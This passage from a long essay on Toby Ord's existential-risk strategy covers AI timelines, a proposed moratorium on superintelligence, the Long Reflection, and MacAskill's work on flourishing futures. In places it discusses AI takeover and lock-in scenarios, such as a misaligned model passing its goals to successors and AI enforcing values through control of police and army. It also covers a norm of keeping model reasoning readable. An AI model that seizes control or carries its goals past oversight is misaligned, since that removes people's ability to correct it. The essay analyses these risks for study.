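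Ord's forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2020 risk estimate. If the interval leaves out 10 percent at each end, he now sees about a 90 percent chance of transformative AI within a century. This is a large change from 2020, though the thresholds differ slightly because he was then estimating the chance of AI more intelligent than humanity. The first row below is Ord's calculation, and the other two are inferences from his forecast.

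| Chance of such AI within a century | Chance of losing the future if it comes | Existential risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% |

Anyone who accepts the new forecast and keeps the 1 in 10 must therefore believe that the danger from such AI, once it exists, has almost halved. There are some grounds for this, since models have absorbed human judgements and many reason in words that researchers can read. But companies are racing, and the United States has turned against strong regulation. If the danger has stayed at 20 percent, the risk from AI is 18 percent. With the other 2020 estimates unchanged and the risks independent, the total risk would rise from about 18 percent to about 25 percent. Rounding to the nearest factor of ten, as Ord did in 2024, would hide a change of this size.

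In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord kept his median of 2038. He thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, probably would not cause a runaway increase in intelligence. Writing code may not be what holds research back, because researchers also have to choose experiments and think of new designs, and he thought AI had not yet shown that it could do this. He also expected a delay after any breakthrough. A superintelligent system might enter the workforce like a brilliant graduate with no experience, and take between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

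Even a temporary acceleration worried him. AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and a misaligned model could pass its goals on to the successors it helped design. A major accident might also come without the smaller ones that usually prompt regulation. The first company to accelerate could gain a lead equal to many years of progress, which would intensify the race and concentrate power.

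Four months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

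The finding bears directly on Ord's main reason for expecting a delay, because he doubted that faster coding would mean much faster research, and METR estimated the pace of progress itself. An intelligence explosion would also require each improvement in AI to speed up the next, even with no additional computing power, and whether that would happen remains an open question. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the evidence a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

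Others see a more immediate danger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half.

METR's evidence is limited because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Better evidence may not come soon, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Ord's broad range already included about a 10 percent chance of arrival in the first three years. METR's finding is a good reason to raise that chance, but it does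 not rule out the later dates.

### A moratorium and the two strands of security

Ord's main proposal in July 2026 was a moratorium on superintelligence. He preferred that word to "pause" because a pause suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium continues until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He had not settled where to draw the line, which could be a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their annual growth, or a cap on the computing power companies may use for automated AI research.

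His reasons were safety and legitimacy. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe, and he thinks people who impose an enormous risk on strangers should meet ordinary standards of evidence. He also thinks Silicon Valley, or even the West, should not decide whether to build it before most of the world has seriously considered the question, and that building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wants it.

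A moratorium would need the United States and China to agree, and Ord thinks they could. As AI becomes more capable, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems and will want to protect their families and countries. Racing for dominance is a poor alternative, because a country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would have a strong incentive to strike first.

The main obstacle is checking that both sides comply. Ord suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, or the destruction of equal amounts of computing capacity on each side. He compares this with the Cold War, when the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. The comparison gives some reason to think that limits on hardware could be verified, but a secret improvement in software would be much harder to detect.

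Ord also considers moral norms important. Human cloning is rare mainly because most researchers don't want to do it, and he thinks AI researchers could come to feel the same way about some of their work. His main example is research that would improve a model's performance but make its reasoning unreadable. Developers already seem reluctant to do this, and the norm should become harder to break the longer it lasts. But they would gain far more commercially from superintelligence than from unreadable reasoning, so a norm against building superintelligence would face much stronger pressure.

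A moratorium could serve both strands of existential security. It would help preserve humanity's potential, as an ordinary pause could, by giving people time to work on alignment before the most dangerous systems exist. The treaties, inspections and norms behind a moratorium could also protect humanity later, if they outlasted the first emergency. Ord did not argue for the moratorium in these terms in July, but the link follows from his 2024 talk, where he described existential security as including international norms, then treaties and governance.

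A moratorium would have to be very durable to provide protection. If it had a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have only even odds of lasting 69 years. Ord accepts that it could also backfire. It might provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit with a growing stock of chips, ready to race when it ended. He suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. That would make enforcement easier at first, but if better methods allowed people to build superintelligence with fewer chips, governments would have to monitor many more chips.

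## The Long Reflection and the fulfilment of humanity's potential

The Long Reflection is the second phase of Ord's strategy, in which a secure humanity works out which future would be best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the idea, quotes the passages of the book that define it. In Ord's view, people should look for the true answers to moral questions if there are any, and otherwise for the answers they would all reach under an ideal process of reflection. He allows that some disputes may survive this process, in which case he would settle for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In a note, he discusses deals between people who disagree, such as dividing the galaxies between them.

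Ord guesses that the Long Reflection would be worth "centuries (or more)". The economist Robin Hanson collected some longer proposals in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), where he also attacked the whole plan. Hilary Greaves and colleagues wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years in the 2019 research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years in 2019, and MacAskill suggested perhaps a million.

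The name comes from MacAskill, who described the idea in interviews in 2018. He started from the history of moral error. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today probably hold some equally bad views without noticing. In an interview quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He thought this would be a trivial delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years. As a share of a billion years, 10,000 years is like seven hours in an eighty-year life. The comparison shows that humanity would have time for a long reflection, but not how long moral inquiry needs.

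Ordinary life would go on during the Long Reflection. People could do science and philosophy, argue in public and try out different ways of living. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill adds that fairly free migration would give some evidence about which societies are better to live in. Irreversible choices would have to wait. Haydn Belfield notes in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021) that supporters usually have in mind large-scale space settlement and the redesign of human beings.

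### What humanity could achieve

Ord leaves the plan for the third phase to be chosen during the second, and instead describes humanity's potential. Professional Security's review of the book lists three headings for this: duration, scale and quality. Earth may stay habitable for another half a billion years or more, and stars will shine for trillions. If people can reach one other star and build a growing settlement there, much of the galaxy may come within reach, and perhaps other galaxies too. Lives could also be far better, with less disease and violence, richer friendships and fewer early deaths.

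Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he meant the achievements he describes as lower bounds, which humanity could reach without much more technology than it has now. One example is moving Earth's living things to a new home when the ageing Sun makes the planet too hot. Wiblin found this vision very conservative. Ord had deliberately kept it that way because strange futures repel many readers, who then assume that the whole argument depends on them. He said people should not transform humanity if they think the result would be worse.

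This openness is relevant to an objection from Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism (the view that protecting the longterm future is a leading moral priority). Torres argues that the concept of existential risk already contains a commitment to transforming humanity and settling space. The objection fits the definition Torres criticises, Bostrom's, under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, whether it dies out or just stops advancing. It would be a catastrophe under this definition if people chose to stay on Earth with modest technology, even if they were content.

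Belfield replies that Ord's definition avoids this. People who reflected and then decided never to leave Earth or alter themselves would be using their potential in one particular way, not destroying it. The case for safety doesn't depend on a vast future either. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives eighty years, another million years on Earth would contain about 125 trillion lives.

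Belfield's reply rebuts the charge about the definition. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, raises the related objection that some of the movement's most prominent champions promote biological enhancement to create a transhuman species. If people with that aim dominated the Long Reflection, its result could be predictable even if its rules were completely open.

### The cost of waiting

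Waiting has a price, because the universe is expanding and carries whole galaxies beyond humanity's reach every year. That might seem to call for a rush into space. But in *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year, and he argues that the fraction is what matters. A delay of a million years would therefore cost

1,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

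An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly everything, so one percentage point of risk is worth about 1 percent of the reachable universe. Humanity would lose that much by waiting

0.01 × 5,000,000,000 = 50,000,000 years

If a delay of ten million years lowered existential risk by a single percentage point, it would repay its cost five times over.

In one century, the expansion of the universe removes about 1 in 50 million of the galaxies humanity could reach. Any existential risk above 1 in 50 million per century is therefore a bigger threat to the future than the loss of those galaxies. The table compares the two losses, first at Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century and then at his estimate of natural risk alone.

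| Length of the wait | Reachable universe lost | Chance of catastrophe at 1 in 6 per century | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 84% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | almost 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.02% | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

At today's level of risk, humanity would probably not survive long enough to finish even a short reflection, which is why Ord puts security first. The table also shows that the longest proposals require far more safety than the shorter ones. If people eliminated all human-made risk but left natural risk unchanged, they could reflect for 1,000 years quite safely, but they would probably not survive a million.

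This risk counts against waiting only if acting sooner, for example by settling distant stars, would make humanity safer. Unlike a civilisation in danger, a secure one would have almost no reason to hurry before it knew what it wanted.

The calculation also assumes that a future's value is proportional to the share of the universe it can use. If a few galaxies would be nearly as good as billions, delay loses even less value. But the figure leaves out the people who live during the wait. If changing human biology could greatly extend life, and the rules of the Long Reflection forbade such changes, many generations would die early for the sake of a better decision later.

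### Whether humanity could wait

Hanson's main objection is that nobody could prevent irreversible change without controlling almost everything. Small local choices add up, and within a few decades they change a society so deeply that reversing them would be enormously expensive. Stopping this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. He thinks it would amount to a world government. The reflection might also never end. People would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal, and if ending it required a broad consensus, a small group could block the decision forever.

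A defender can answer that the Long Reflection has to prevent only a few kinds of act, such as sending settlers to other stars, and can leave fashions, laws and economies free to change. This plan would be much less oppressive than the one Hanson describes, but it would still need enforcement. One group that launched self-copying machines towards other stars could end the wait for everyone, so the ban would have to hold everywhere for as long as the reflection lasted. A fixed end date would reduce the danger of a permanent regime, although the people in charge at the time might extend it.

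*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that a protected society would become worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are flattering or useful for shaming rivals. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do so. Supporters of the Long Reflection may not intend to stop growth, as the essay acknowledges, and Ord's version doesn't require it. The resources of the solar system would allow a great deal of growth before anyone had to settle another star.

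Koehler asked Ord whether the Long Reflection would turn into tribal politics. Ord agreed that this was a real danger. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to hold power, and present political debate falls far short of that. But he had some hope that much of the thinking could happen before the stakes become obvious. Philosophers and other writers already discuss ideal futures, and nobody fights hard over the subject because nobody can yet act on it.

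Relying mainly on philosophers to do this thinking also has problems. Ord compares the Long Reflection to the Renaissance, but *Reading List Preview* points out that most people took no part in it. Those who enjoy reflection might conclude that anyone who disagrees with them has simply not reflected enough.

People may also never agree. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives reasons to expect this whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, they may seem alien to most people, and people could learn them without wanting to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who want the greatest total happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

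Wealth also does not reliably make people act on moral ideals. By the essays' estimate, the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

Ord wrote in 2020 that if agreement proves impossible, the Long Reflection should aim for the best achievable compromise. Dividing the galaxies would work well between people who mainly care about their own share, but badly for someone who thinks cruelty is intolerable wherever it occurs, because no number of galaxies of their own would make up for cruelty in someone else's. A bargain also tends to favour whoever is strongest at the time, which is the kind of outcome Ord wants to avoid.

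### Choices that may not wait

Ord's strategy assumes that humanity becomes secure before it has to make lasting choices, but advanced AI may reverse that order. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how AI could make a set of values permanent. A dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions drifted, the stored copies could be used to check them. Leaders who never died, or who could design the next generation's preferences, would remove the main ways values have changed in the past.

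Space may also force an early choice. *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, warns that a single country or company could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing the resources of the solar system. These resources include about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a rule against settling other stars would not stop anyone from seizing them.

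Ord's proposed moratorium on superintelligence is one way to keep his phases in order. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill suggests that with enough artificial thinkers, the reflection itself might not take long in calendar time. But people would still have to understand the result well enough to accept it, and they would first have to decide which systems to trust. In 2018, MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred AI that offers arguments and leaves the judgement to people.

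Ord's advice to put safety first and leave the ideal world for later works for dangers such as engineered pandemics, which people can prevent while deciding almost nothing about what they should value. It works much less well for AI, because the people who build and govern AI systems must give them some values, or at least decide whom the systems should obey. Some reflection therefore has to come before security, and the early decisions should be as easy to reverse as possible. MacAskill's proposals include explicitly temporary commitments for this reason.

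### Surviving and still choosing badly

Koehler also asked Ord about a humanity that survives but does the wrong thing with its future. Ord does not count this as an existential catastrophe. He has in mind people who follow a bad path for millions of years and could turn back at any time, but never do. Their potential is lost gradually, with no single moment of loss, and Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential. A permanent dystopia still counts as a catastrophe because the lock-in is fairly sudden.

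Ord draws the distinction for a practical reason: sudden losses have enough in common that people can study them together, whereas a definition that covered every disappointing future would be much vaguer. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because it may treat two equally bad futures differently. Both could begin with a civilisation that is free, peaceful and wrong about what matters. If its people stay on Earth and never change their minds, Ord calls the result a failure. If they send out machines that nobody can call back and that fill the galaxies with something worthless, the launch destroys humanity's potential and seems to meet his definition of a catastrophe, even though the launchers believe they are fulfilling that potential.

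The first case is also less open than it looks. MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the rulers of a locked-in society may be able to change course but never do. If the chance that they change is one in a billion, their freedom to change adds almost nothing to the expected value of the future. Ord's distinction depends on whether people could turn back, not on how likely they are to, so his estimate of 1 in 6 leaves out some futures that are as bad as those it includes.

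How much this omission matters depends on how good the future will be if humanity survives. MacAskill uses "Surviving" for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century and "Flourishing" for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, measured as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve. He illustrates this with 80 percent for Surviving and 10 percent for Flourishing, which are close to his own views. Removing all the risk would then add 2 percent of the best feasible value (20 percent × 10 percent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent × 90 percent), which is 36 times as much.

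In general, if S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future given survival, the ratio is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

This is greater than 1 whenever F is smaller than S. With Ord's risk of 1 in 6, S is about 83 percent, so bad choices are the larger problem unless surviving futures are, on average, at least 83 percent as good as the best. That seems too optimistic given the obstacles above, though someone who expects the Long Reflection to happen and succeed might believe it.

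The figure of 10 percent is much less secure than the formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend it by imagining a world of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and a restored natural environment, that could still have serious flaws. It might mistreat digital minds, for example, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They think the value of a future may be the product of many such factors, so that a few mistakes ruin the total. With five factors, a society that achieved 60 percent on each would reach only about 8 percent of the best possible value.

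They admit that the conclusion is unintuitive. If most wonderful futures are worth less than half of the best one, people should prefer a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to the certainty of that happy world. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the scale of value. Anyone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as possible should put Flourishing far above 10 percent, and Ord's emphasis on survival then looks right.

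MacAskill claims only that improving the distant future and reducing known risks have roughly similar priority, because nobody knows how to do the former as reliably. The two also overlap, since the patience and institutions that Ord wants as lasting safeguards would probably improve humanity's choices as well as its chance of survival.

MacAskill now prefers a broader goal than the Long Reflection. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he calls it viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It could take the form of the Long Reflection, or of Robert Nozick's idea of many communities that pursue different ideals and that people are free to leave. A more exact definition requires the society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

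A society with no existential risk would still fail this test if its future would on average be only 10 percent as good as the best. MacAskill therefore wants low risk together with other conditions, including open options, people willing to examine their values, and collective decisions in which better arguments tend to win. He calls the list provisional and has yet to show that a society with all these features would reach 50 percent.
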